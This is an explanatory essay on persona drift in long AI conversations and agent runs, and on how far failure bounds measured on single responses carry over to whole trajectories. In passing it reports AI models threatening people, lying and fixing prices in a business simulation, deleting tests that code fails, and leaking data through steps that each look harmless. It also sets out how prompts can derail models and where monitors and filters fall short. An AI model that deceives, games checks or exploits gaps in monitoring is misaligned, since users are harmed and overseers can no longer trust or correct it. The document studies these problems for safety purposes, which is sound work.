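# Persona drift in long conversations and agent runs, and what it means for bounds on model behaviour

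## What a bound on a model's character says, and what persona drift is

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained further to continue conversations as one helpful character. A bound on such a model's behaviour is a limit on how likely something is to go wrong, such as the claim that the model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of taking on the persona of a mass murderer. The easiest way to check a claim like that is to send the model many separate questions and read the answers. But people talk to these systems for hours, software agents built on them take thousands of actions in a row, and the model's character can change along the way. Researchers call this change persona drift, and because of it, a limit measured on single answers may not hold forty turns into a conversation.

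### How a model's own words become its input

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set out the loop formally. From the text so far the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, the drawn token joins the text, and the loop starts again. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁ to y_L, the probability of the whole response is a product:

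Pr(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L−1)

Every factor depends on the earlier draws, so an odd word near the start of a response changes the odds for everything after it.

A model's earlier responses also affect its later ones. A turn is one user message plus the model's response to it, and the context is all the text the model conditions on when it writes. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the context includes the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the definitions of any tools, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier responses. If the third response contained a cruel joke, the model writes the fourth as the continuation of a conversation in which the assistant makes cruel jokes.

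An agent run adds more sources of text. An agent is a model that can act through software, for example by running commands or searching the web, and that receives the results. A step is one action and its result. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) notes that tool results, the model's own reasoning and user messages all accumulate in the context. Much of this text, such as error logs, web pages and other people's files, comes from neither the user nor the deployer. A trajectory is the whole conversation or run, from first input to last output, and it can be very long. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work with coding agents. One session that it studied closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

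Sessions of that length outgrow the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can take in. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes the usual remedy, context compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Of the 57 sessions, 42 had been compacted at least once. After compaction, the agent continues from its own account of what took place. Developers can substitute their own summarisation prompt if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. A summary of a long debugging session, for example, could plausibly leave out an early instruction about tone or character.

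### Persona and persona drift

A persona is the character that a model's output expresses: its manner, stated identity, values and aims. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model trained to predict books and web forums learns to simulate the people in them, and that later training picks out and refines one such character, the Assistant. They distinguish the Assistant from the network that produces it, much as a reader distinguishes a character in a novel from the novelist. They are unsure how complete this account is, and they leave open whether some goal-directed behaviour has a source outside any character. Defining a persona by the output avoids that question, because one can check what a model wrote and did without settling what, if anything, lies behind it.

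The Assistant is the helpful persona a model adopts by default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open-weight models by comparing each model's internal activations when it answered as itself with its activations when it played one of 275 roles. The persona is less clearly defined than its name suggests. In its summary of that work, Anthropic concedes that even the people who shape the Assistant do not fully know who it is. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relays a harsher view from the writer nostalgebraist, who describes the Assistant as an underspecified fictional character that the model fills in with whatever patterns its training data offered.

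Persona drift occurs when the expressed persona changes during a trajectory in a way the developer or deployer did not intend. The literature uses the term in two opposite ways. *Attractor States* and Lu and colleagues use it for movement away from the default character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for divergence from an assigned role, in which case the model may well end up back at its default. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) concerns the same kind of reversion in agents whose assigned persona remains in the conversation history but has lost its privileged place in the system-level instructions. Both uses fit the definition, but they have quite different implications for safety. For example, an agent that a deployer set up as a ruthless negotiator has drifted if it slides back into the polite Assistant, but it has presumably become less likely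 to threaten anybody.

Drift and failure are separate quantities. Ding and colleagues use "drift" to mean any change in the observable style of an assistant's answers relative to a matched reference, without assuming an inner self that changes. One of their examples is a model that disclaims preferences in a fresh chat but names Python as its favourite language after a long coding session. This counts as drift but is hardly dangerous. Drift matters to a bound because it can change the hazard, which is the probability of failure at the next turn given the history so far and no failure yet.

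Persona drift is easy to confuse with role-play on request and with the effects of a deliberate attack. In role-play, the persona changes because the user wanted it to. Marks and colleagues compare a child who bullies with a child who plays a bully in the school play. The actions look alike, but what they reveal about the child depends on the context. In a deliberate attack, a user writes input designed to make the model misbehave, often by ordering it to be some "evil AI". Anthropic reserves the phrase "organic persona drift" for slips that arise from the natural flow of a conversation. An attack and organic drift may produce identical output, but attacks and ordinary use are different sets of inputs, so a bound that holds for one need not hold for the other.

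Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its original goal during a run. An agent can stay courteous while it stops repairing a program and starts deleting the tests that the program fails. An agent might also keep its goal while its character changes. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It kept to its goal, but this was persona drift only if it began the run dealing honestly.

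### Why "never" turns into "with probability below p"

The claim that a model will never adopt a mass murderer's persona means that the probability is exactly zero. This is nearly always false for a model that samples its output. The softmax, the last operation before each token is sampled, uses exponentials to turn the model's raw scores into probabilities, and exponentials are always positive. Every token therefore has a positive probability, and so does any sequence of tokens, including a killer's monologue, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

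That fact is weak on its own. A particular monologue of 100 tokens, each with probability one in a hundred, has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is too small to matter. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the strings that a reader would call such a monologue. Nobody can compute this total exactly, because the number of possible responses is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. Nazeri and colleagues, who describe the harm probability of a well-trained model as possibly tiny but "rarely exactly zero", look for upper and lower bounds on it instead.

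Turning off the randomness in a model's sampling does not remove probability from claims about its behaviour. Temperature is the setting that controls how widely the draws spread. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most likely token, and other settings exclude the unlikely tail. For a fixed prompt, some strings then have probability zero. But according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, commercial model services still give varying outputs at temperature zero. Some models no longer offer the setting. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many vendors' models, lists temperature among the parameters that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. Even when a string has probability zero for one prompt, a claim about the model has to cover all the prompts that might arrive, and it is uncertain which one will.

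### The five parts of a bound

To be usable, a bound that puts the probability of failure below p must also specify what counts as failure, the unit the probability applies to, the inputs and horizon it covers, and the confidence level.

Before bad behaviour can be bounded, someone has to define it as an event that either occurs or doesn't. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) starts from a score between −1 and +1 for every sentence. Nazeri and colleagues use a function that labels a text harmless or harmful, which in practice is a blocklist, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also require that once the opening of a response counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too, even one that ends with an apology. This rule is sensible for a bomb recipe but more doubtful for a persona, since a response can open with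 a killer's threat and close by explaining that this was the sample passage the user had wanted.

When the event being tested for is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A judge that wrongly flags one clean response in a thousand will raise about a thousand false alarms in a million clean responses, in a test meant to find a single real case. Character is also hard to grade consistently. When Ding and colleagues compared different judges' assessments of how Assistant-like a set of answers was, agreement was κ = 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

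A response-level bound limits the probability that a single response fails. A trajectory-level bound limits the probability that a failure occurs anywhere in a trajectory of stated length. That length, measured in turns or steps, is called the horizon. A one-in-a-million bound is much stronger for a trajectory than for a single response, because a trajectory has many points at which a failure could occur. It is easy to set the horizon too short. Ding and colleagues describe earlier studies of persona stability as mostly scripted chats of tens of turns, while the sessions they collected had between 28 and 2,484 user turns. A bound with a horizon of 20 turns would not have covered any of those sessions in full.

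A distributional bound holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs, and a worst-case bound holds for every input in a stated set. Nazeri and colleagues consider a narrower case, a single fixed prompt, where the only randomness is the model's own sampling. Wolf and colleagues show how wide the gap between average and worst case can be. They assume that a model's output is a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and that the two are different enough to tell apart. Under that assumption, some prompt brings out the ill-behaved component however small its weight, and longer prompts do so more reliably. If the assumption is even roughly right, a model can meet a one-in-a-million limit on failures in ordinary traffic and still fail routinely on a prompt built to make it fail.

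The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argues that no finite amount of testing can show that a model is safe, because a model that tells the truth and one that tells the truth only until it gains power will pass all the same tests up to that moment. This seems correct as an objection to claims about every possible situation that rest on tests alone. It has less force against a distributional bound, which doesn't cover situations outside its distribution. The practical worry with such a bound is that the model will meet those situations in deployment.

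For conversations, the distribution has to cover later user messages as well as opening ones. A person's message at turn ten depends on what the model wrote at turn nine, so the bound needs some description of how users react. Testers often generate these reactions with a simulated user, which is a second language model playing the human. The resulting number applies to real people only to the extent that the simulated user behaves like them.

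A model that never fails in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the standard way to bound that rate. After n independent samples without a failure, its upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence (α = 0.01), a thousand samples without a failure give a limit of about 0.53%, and a limit below one in a million requires roughly 5.3 million such samples. The 99% means that if the whole test were repeated many times, at least 99% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

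### The mass murderer, three ways

"The model will never adopt a mass-murderer persona" leaves all five parts unspecified, and most of the difficulty comes from the event. "Adopt" could mean playing a murderer in fiction, speaking like one unprompted, or acting like one.

When a user asks for a thriller, the model writes the killer's lines. Lu and colleagues had a judge sort responses into full role-playing (the model takes on the role completely and does not mention being an AI), partial role-playing, and none. A good villain's monologue would count as full role-playing. Novelists want such monologues, so limiting the probability of full role-playing to one in a million would in effect ban crime writing. The maker of a reading tutor for small children might want that ban, and could enforce it with a classifier that sees only the response. Most other products would need to limit other failures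 inside fiction, such as a passage with working instructions for a poison, which a judge could detect only if it knew about poisons.

Now suppose the model speaks as a killer when nobody asked it to. Its words could be identical to those in the thriller, so a judge that reads only the response cannot tell the two cases apart. The judge has to see the trajectory up to that point, and it needs a rule for when a request lapses. It would need that rule if, for example, the user wrote "thanks, that's enough of the story" and the next answer still came in the murderer's voice. The judge in Ding and colleagues' main test saw only a question and an answer. This usefully hid which condition it was grading, and it was enough because the questions were plain, but it would not be enough here. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened to kill a philosophy professor and to unleash a deadly virus, as Arvan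 recounts in Scientific American. Whether those threats belong in the count depends on what the user had typed before them.

A full statement of a bound on unprompted speech might be: "With 99% confidence, in a conversation drawn from this service's ordinary traffic, there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that judge J will mark any response in the first 100 turns as unrequested speech in the character of a mass killer." If the bound instead covered every conversation a user could hold, it would be a worst-case claim, which no number of sampled conversations can establish.

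An agent can also pursue a killer's aims through its tools. The evidence is then in its commands, purchases and messages to third parties, even if the prose around them is polite. The unit almost has to be the whole trajectory, because a lethal plan can consist of steps that each look harmless, and the inputs have to include any web pages and files the agent might read. Lethal actions don't always show murderous aims, since an agent that shuts down a hospital's ventilation because it misread a server name may kill people without any murderous persona. The bound can require a judge to infer aims from the whole run, which is slow and contestable. Replacing the persona with a list of forbidden actions makes the bound far easier to check, but it is then no longer a bound on character.

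None of these limits implies another. An agent can act without announcing it, so a low rate of murderous speech doesn't limit the rate of murderous action. A chatbot without tools trivially meets any limit on action, whatever it says to users.

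## Theory: from a bound on one response to a bound on a whole trajectory

Suppose a developer has defined failure and shown that a single response fails with probability at most e. If this bound holds in every context a trajectory can reach, elementary probability gives a bound for the whole trajectory. Most of the difficulty in bounding persona drift is in showing that e holds in all of those contexts.

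### Adding up the risk of each response

Let Fₜ be the event that response t fails. A trajectory of T responses contains a failure if at least one of F₁ to F_T occurs, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound:

Pr(F₁ or F₂ or … or F_T) ≤ Pr(F₁) + Pr(F₂) + … + Pr(F_T) ≤ T · e

The second inequality relies on the proviso. Whatever the earlier turns contained, response t fails with probability at most e, so its failure probability averaged over all possible histories is also at most e. The argument does not require the turns to be independent. If e is one in a million and an agent takes 10,000 steps, the chance of a failure somewhere in the run is at most 1%. To bound that chance at one in a million, the developer would need an e of 10⁻¹⁰ per step.

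Dependence between turns only affects how much the union bound overstates the risk. If every bad run contains exactly one failure, the sum of the probabilities is exact. At the other extreme, one run in a million might fail at every turn while the others never fail. For runs of 10,000 turns, the union bound would then be 10,000 times the true risk of one in a million. Only data from deployed systems can show where real conversations fall between these extremes.

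The proviso can be relaxed a little, because e only has to limit the average failure rate at each turn across the histories that actually occur at that turn. A few contexts with very high failure rates are then tolerable if they are rare enough. But the developer still needs evidence from turn 50 to make a claim about turn 50.

A test on short, fresh prompts measures only Pr(F₁). A model that never fails in its first 49 turns and always fails at the fiftieth would pass any number of single-question tests, even though every 50-turn conversation with it would end in failure. Real models are unlikely to be that abrupt, but ruling such behaviour out takes either evidence from long contexts or an argument that links long contexts to short ones. By one standard argument, if no context is more than K times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in the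 test. However, a 50-turn context has probability zero in a test made of opening questions, so no finite K exists.

### Hazards and endless horizons

The union bound gives an upper limit. For an exact expression, let qₜ be the average hazard at turn t among the trajectories that have not yet failed. Then:

Pr(no failure in T turns) = (1 − q₁) · (1 − q₂) · … · (1 − q_T)

This product rule holds however strongly the turns depend on one another, because each qₜ is already conditional on no failure in the earlier turns. With every qₜ at one in a million, 10,000 turns give a failure probability of 0.995%, barely below the union bound's 1%. Over a million turns, the product rule gives 63%, while the union bound gives 100%, which is uninformative.

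Using the first-turn failure rate for every factor underestimates the chance that a conversation fails if the hazard rises over time, which is the usual worry about drift. It can also overestimate that chance. Suppose 1% of conversations have a hazard of 10% per turn and the rest have none. The first-turn failure rate is 0.1%, and applying it to every turn gives a predicted failure rate of about 4.9% for 50-turn conversations. The true figure is about 1%. The risky conversations fail early and drop out, so the average hazard among the survivors falls even though no individual conversation has become safer.

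Hazards also determine what we can guarantee about a run that never ends. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, study agents that break a safety rule the user stated many turns earlier, and found this failure in all seven models they tested. They also prove that an agent eventually fails with probability one if its hazard at the k-th opportunity for failure is at least εₖ, whatever safe history led up to it, and the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite. The chance of surviving n opportunities is at most the product of the factors (1 − εₖ). Since 1 − x never exceeds e⁻ˣ, that product is at most exp(−(ε₁ + … + εₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.

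If the hazard never falls below some fixed positive value, failure is certain in the long run. With a constant hazard of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 693,000 opportunities. Failure can still be certain if the hazard shrinks towards zero. If it is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on, the chance of surviving n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero as n grows.

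An agent can have a positive chance of never failing only if its hazards have a finite sum. Shen and colleagues give the example of a hazard that starts at 1/2 and halves at every opportunity. Those hazards add up to 1, and the agent has about a 29% chance of never failing, even though every opportunity carries some risk. A developer who wanted a useful limit would need a much smaller sum. If the hazard started at one in a million and halved every 1,000 steps, the sum would be about 0.14%, and by the union bound the probability of any failure in an endless run would be at most that sum.

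It is hard to see why a language model's hazard would keep falling like that. Shen and colleagues mention several things that can keep failure from becoming certain, including resetting the context, reinforcing the relevant rules, and reaching a state from which no violation is possible. A reset can stop the hazard from climbing, but if each fresh context still carries a one-in-a-million hazard, the sum remains infinite. A program that checks each action before it runs can reduce the hazard of a specific forbidden action to zero, as long as the check covers that action and never fails. There is no obvious equivalent for character, so a bound on persona will in practice need a stated, finite horizon.

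Shen and colleagues count "safety-critical opportunities" rather than turns, and there can be far fewer of them. If an agent takes 10,000 steps but could delete a file at only 40 of them, the bound on wrongful deletions depends on those 40 steps rather than all 10,000. Every response is an opportunity for murderous speech, so a bound on that grows with the number of responses.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, make the more sweeping claim that every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety. They assign each step of an agent run to one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From 285 runs they estimate how often agents move from one level to another, and they treat these moves as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends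 only on the present one. Eventual violation follows from how they set up the chain, because data exposure and tool use can only go up, and an agent can reach the violated level from every other level but can never leave it. The runs lasted between 2 and 25 steps, far too short to test a claim about endless runs.

Their short-horizon estimates are more informative. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an estimated 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and code debugging, the estimate was below 5% at every starting risk level. A single hazard averaged over all four kinds of task would have described none of them well. In the pooled data, agents at the second-lowest level looked more likely to violate within five steps than agents at the level just short of violation (46% against 30%), largely because the lower level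 was disproportionately common in the risky communication tasks. The absolute figures call for some caution because the labelling rules are based on which tool an agent used, not what it sent, so an email with properly anonymised data could count as a leak.

### When every step is permitted

So far, we have assumed that a trajectory fails only if some response in it fails. Some tests define failure this way. For example, *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion. The union bound fits that definition exactly, but not harm that arises from a combination of steps.

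Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves what it needs to a working file, and sends the result through an external email service. A reviewer who saw these actions one at a time would probably approve all of them, but the email includes the raw customer data, so the sequence is a leak. Their formal definition covers runs in which every action is safe given its immediate context but the run as a whole violates a safety property. A test of single responses would give an e of zero for such a run, so the bound for the whole run, T times e, would also be zero despite the leak.

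Character can go wrong in the same way. A companion chatbot might find some small reason, in each of sixty turns, for the user not to call a friend. A judge would not find any single message controlling, but most people who read all sixty would call the character controlling.

The union bound holds again if the judge reads the whole trajectory so far and flags the first response at which it amounts to a violation. Every violation has such a response, so the risks add up as before, with e now the probability that a response completes a violation. Shen and colleagues similarly count unacceptable resulting states as failures, alongside forbidden actions. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to defences, and argues that control over an agent's next action must draw on evidence from the entire interaction. However, developers can't measure this new e on isolated responses,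 so they again need long contexts.

Giving the judge a little history may not be enough. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a language-model judge that saw one action at a time. It caught 53% of the violating runs and raised false alarms on 38% of the safe ones. When it saw the three most recent actions, it caught 58% and raised false alarms on 47%. Their own monitor, which keeps a running record of the agent's risk level, caught 95% with false alarms on 12%. The comparison favors the monitor because much the same rules produce both its readings and the labels it has to predict. The test set was also small, with only 72 runs. Still, a window of three actions leaves out a confidential file that the agent opened ten steps earlier.

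Sometimes even the whole visible history isn't enough to tell whether an action breaks a policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that the user has approved and that look appropriate, but that break an organisation's policy because the agent can't see the relevant fact, such as a detail about a customer or something from earlier in the session. Labelling the runs is also hard. When Wu and Gong checked 600 of them by hand, they changed 32 labels (5.3%) that they had originally assigned according to the test case. Errors at that rate would be far more common than the violations a one-in-a-million bound allows.

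### Two senses of a larger space

One objection to trajectory-level bounds is that a guarantee must cover many more possibilities for a conversation than for a single response. Whether this matters depends on the kind of guarantee.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each additional token multiplies the number of possible contexts by 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations of 20,000 tokens. Exhaustive testing is therefore impossible even for single prompts of 1,000 tokens, not just for long conversations.

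A worst-case proof therefore has to sort contexts into groups and find one argument that covers each group. This grouping can lose the guarantee, as Zhong and Zhu (2026) prove in *AI Harness* for a finite model of an agent and its harness, the software that decides what to do with each action the agent proposes. A natural simplification is to discard the history and keep only the current state of the system and a list of every action the agent might propose in that state. The harness then needs a single response to each proposal that is safe after every history that leads to that state. Such a response may not exist, even though the list of actions is complete.

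Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer's account. In one history the customer has demanded the deletion and the law requires it, while in another the customer has only asked how deletion works. The database looks the same in both. With the history, the harness can allow the first deletion and block the second. Without it, the harness must treat both cases the same way and will be wrong in one of them, so no certificate is possible. Zhong and Zhu construct an example with only two kinds of history and two possible proposals in which the simplification eliminates the entire certified region. Context compaction causes a similar problem if the summary leaves out a distinction that the proof relied on.

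Random sampling avoids this problem. The number of trajectories a tester needs depends on the failure probability and the desired confidence, not on the number of trajectories that could have occurred. Similarly, a random poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in a country of 3 million. Longer trajectories still cost more to test, because a trajectory of T responses takes T times as much computing as a single response, but this cost grows much more slowly than the number of contexts.

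Testing whole runs need not take more computing than testing single responses. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, showing with 99% confidence that at most 1% of 10,000-step runs fail takes about 530 runs without a failure, or 5.3 million steps. Almost exactly as many single responses without a failure are needed to show that at most one response in a million fails, and the union bound then gives the same 1% limit for a whole run. But only the long runs put the model in the contexts that long runs produce.

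Sampling is reliable only if the sampled trajectories resemble those in use. If all of a tester's simulated users leave after 30 turns, even a billion samples provide no evidence about turn 200. The size of the space of contexts also matters again if someone is looking for a context that makes the model fail. A context with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ in ordinary traffic will never appear in a random sample, but a determined user might find it.

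### The model as a mixture of characters

Behavior Expectation Bounds, the framework that Wolf and colleagues developed, offer an account of how a context could bring out a rare character. The framework writes the model's probability for any text s as a weighted sum of two components:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight on the ill-behaved component before any text has arrived. These are weights on whole texts. Once the context contains the text s, the odds between the components change according to how well each would have predicted it:

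new odds = α / (1 − α) · P₋(s) / P₊(s)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. Text raises the ill-behaved component's weight if that component is more likely than the well-behaved one to produce it, and lowers the weight if it is less likely.

Wolf and colleagues make two further assumptions for their main theorem. The first, distinguishability, is that when the ill-behaved component writes a text, each new sentence gives on average more than some fixed β nats of evidence for P₋ over P₊. This evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the sentence's probabilities under P₋ and P₊, so one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The second assumption is that the ill-behaved component's expected score, on their scale from −1 to +1, stays at or below some negative number γ whatever prompt comes before.

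Under these assumptions there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the whole model to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is at most:

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The required prompt length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component much rarer increases it only slightly. With ε at 0.1 and β at 5, four sentences are enough when α is one in a million, and five when α is one in a billion. The theorem rules out a worst-case bound over prompts of unlimited length, but not one over a distribution of prompts.

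Conversations are harder to derail, because the model's own replies also count as evidence. If a user asks for something vile and the model declines and explains why, the well-behaved component is more likely to produce that refusal, so the odds shift back towards it. In the conversation theorem, which needs some additional assumptions, the total amount of user text has to grow in proportion to everything the model has said. Wolf and colleagues' estimates for Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, imply that offsetting each sentence of reply takes about 1.5 sentences of user text, plus smaller terms. Assistants tend to write much more than their users, so in this theory their replies substantially stabilise the conversation. Once the ill-behaved component has started to produce the replies, they shift the odds towards that component instead.

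Drawing text from a mixture is equivalent to choosing one component at the start, with probability α of choosing the bad one, and using it to generate every response. If nobody is trying to derail the conversation and the user's messages are equally likely under both components, the responses all come from the bad component with probability α, however long the conversation is. This is the case of extreme dependence described earlier, where one conversation in a million is bad throughout and the rest are clean. The model's own words raise the bad component's weight in a few conversations and lower it in most, with no change on average. In this theory, a systematic drift towards the bad component has to come from text that users and tools supply.

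To illustrate how fast this could happen with invented numbers, suppose a component has a prior weight of one in a million and each turn adds 0.5 nats of evidence in its favour, after allowing for the model's own replies. The component's log-odds start at about −13.8, so it reaches even odds after about 28 turns (13.8 / 0.5).

| Turns so far | Weight on the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
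| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 35 | 97.5% |

A test on fresh questions would find this model almost perfectly safe. Multiplying its one-in-a-million rate by 28 turns would give 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 20,000. The union bound still holds, but e is higher than one in a million in the later contexts. Better training of the usual kind would not help much. Cutting the prior weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would delay even odds only from turn 28 to turn 42.

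The evidence per turn matters far more. At a net 0.2 nats per turn, it would take 70 turns to reach even odds, and at zero or below it would never happen, at least on average.

### Does a real model fit the assumptions?

Any language model can be written as a mixture. Wolf and colleagues point out that one can group its training data by source, treat each source as a component, and sort the components into better and worse. The substantive assumptions are that the bad part stays bad after every prompt and that its text remains distinguishable from the good part's.

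Their experiments partly support the theory. As more ill-behaved text was added to the context, the replies of Llama 2 13B fell into two kinds, one ill-behaved and one that tried to avoid the behaviour, as a mixture would produce. The change came after roughly three sentences, close to the length that the fitted parameters implied. But no one knows how to extract a true component from a model, so the experiments used a separately trained copy in place of the bad component. That copy had been trained to display the behaviour, which probably made it easier to distinguish than any character in the original model. The estimates of β, between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary chat, in which nobody selects the text for bad behaviour.

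*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) looks for the updating itself, using text that a model wrote while playing a role. Without the role instruction, the model gave the opening tokens very low probability, but the probabilities rose over the next several dozen tokens. The paper suggests, explicitly as speculation, that this is a sign of belief moving from the Assistant to the role. The result is compatible with a mixture, but any predictor that adapts to style would show something similar. A model can also predict a character's next words without taking over as that character when it is the assistant's turn to speak.

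A constant gain per turn, as in the illustration above, may be too pessimistic. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats examples in the context as Bayesian evidence, and tests this on persona datasets. In those tests the belief shifts with the logarithm of the number of examples, so the hundredth example adds much less than the second. If the evidence after n turns were, say, 2 · ln(n) nats, a component with a prior weight of one in a million would need 1,000 turns to reach even odds. The behaviour can still change suddenly, because a slow shift in log-odds produces a sharp rise in probability near the crossing point. To see the whole curve, the researchers chose datasets that models pick up quickly, so the speed may not carry over to other traits.

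*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents evidence against the Bayesian account. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian learner's predictions have the martingale property: if the learner extends the data with its own predictions, its later predictions should on average stay the same. Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property, found violations, and concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. Their result applies to data whose order is irrelevant, whereas order usually matters in a conversation. Still, it undermines the claim that a model's own words cause no drift on average. A model could become steadily stranger as it reads its own output, even if the user does nothing to cause it, and a mixture of two fixed characters would not describe that change.

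Some failures may have nothing to do with a change of character. Marks and colleagues cite a model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, then corrected itself. They also discuss meaningless strings that make models misbehave, although no character would find them persuasive. They attribute such cases to faults in how the network portrays the Assistant, and compare the strings' effect to that of drunkenness on an author, who then writes a character badly. A bound on output has to cover these failures whether or not the character has changed.

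The softmax leaves bad sentences with some probability even after safety training, but this doesn't imply a positive α, which requires a component that stays bad. A model might write one awful sentence in a billion and return to normal in the next. Better evidence for a lasting component comes from inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe work that found an internal "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. This feature strongly controls the broad misbehaviour the model can acquire from narrow retraining, and it is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in its original training data. So the material for such a character appears to survive safety training. But retraining changes the network's weights, so we can't tell from this finding how easily a conversation alone could bring the character out.

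Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be five times smaller in a model without safety training than in its trained counterpart, and they conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. That would cancel some of the gain from training, because the length of text in the theorem depends mainly on ln(1/α) divided by β. If β rises fivefold, an α of one in a hundred has to fall to one in ten billion to keep that ratio the same. They leave the conjecture as an open question, and their evidence comes from small experiments with two behaviours.

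A real model is probably not an exact mixture of characters. But the mixture theory's qualitative prediction, that evidence can build up in the context until a rare character becomes likely, has moderate support and is enough to discredit a bound that rests on fresh prompts alone. We still need to know how much evidence an ordinary turn adds, which could be positive, zero or negative, and we can't derive it from the theory.

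### What an external filter can guarantee

A filter is a separate program that blocks bad inputs or outputs. If it worked in every context, it would provide the e that the union bound needs, regardless of what happened inside the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that no filter can do this for every possible model.

They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no input filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but take a long, fixed stretch of computing to solve, however clever the solver. It also assumes that the filter has much less computing power than the model it protects, which is realistic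 because companies keep their filters small to save time and money. But the theorem shows only that some such model exists, and the one in the proof is artificial, so it doesn't show that filters fail for Claude or ChatGPT.

The theorem on output filters allows the filter to be more powerful than the model, but it assumes that harm is too hard for either to recognise in the time available. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

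Murderous speech is usually easy to recognise, so the output theorem poses little threat to a bound on it. An agent that pursues lethal aims through many ordinary-looking purchases and messages is much closer to the hard case, where harm is difficult to recognise. Both theorems concern guarantees that must hold for any model and against prompts chosen to cause harm. A developer who wants only a distributional bound can treat the model and its filter as one system and measure how often that system fails in long, realistic runs.

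## Experiments with simulated users: emotional and philosophical conversations

The Assistant Axis study by Lu and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure how far an ordinary conversational turn moves a model away from its usual character. They tracked the internal activity of three models while other language models played users who confided in them, argued with them about consciousness or asked for help with code.

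### Finding the Assistant inside a model

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Researchers can average these vectors, subtract one from another and measure the angle between them. Some directions match recognisable properties of the text, such as flattery.

Lu and colleagues drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. They collected the resulting 1,200 responses per role from each of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge model sorted the responses by how fully they expressed the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't express it. They then averaged the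 activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses, usually at the middle layer, to get a vector for each role. They also collected 1,200 default responses to the same questions, with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is then a subtraction:

v = (mean default activation) − (mean of the vectors for fully played roles)

The position of any later response is the dot product of its average activation with v. A high value means the activation resembles the default Assistant's, and a low value means it resembles the average of the other characters.

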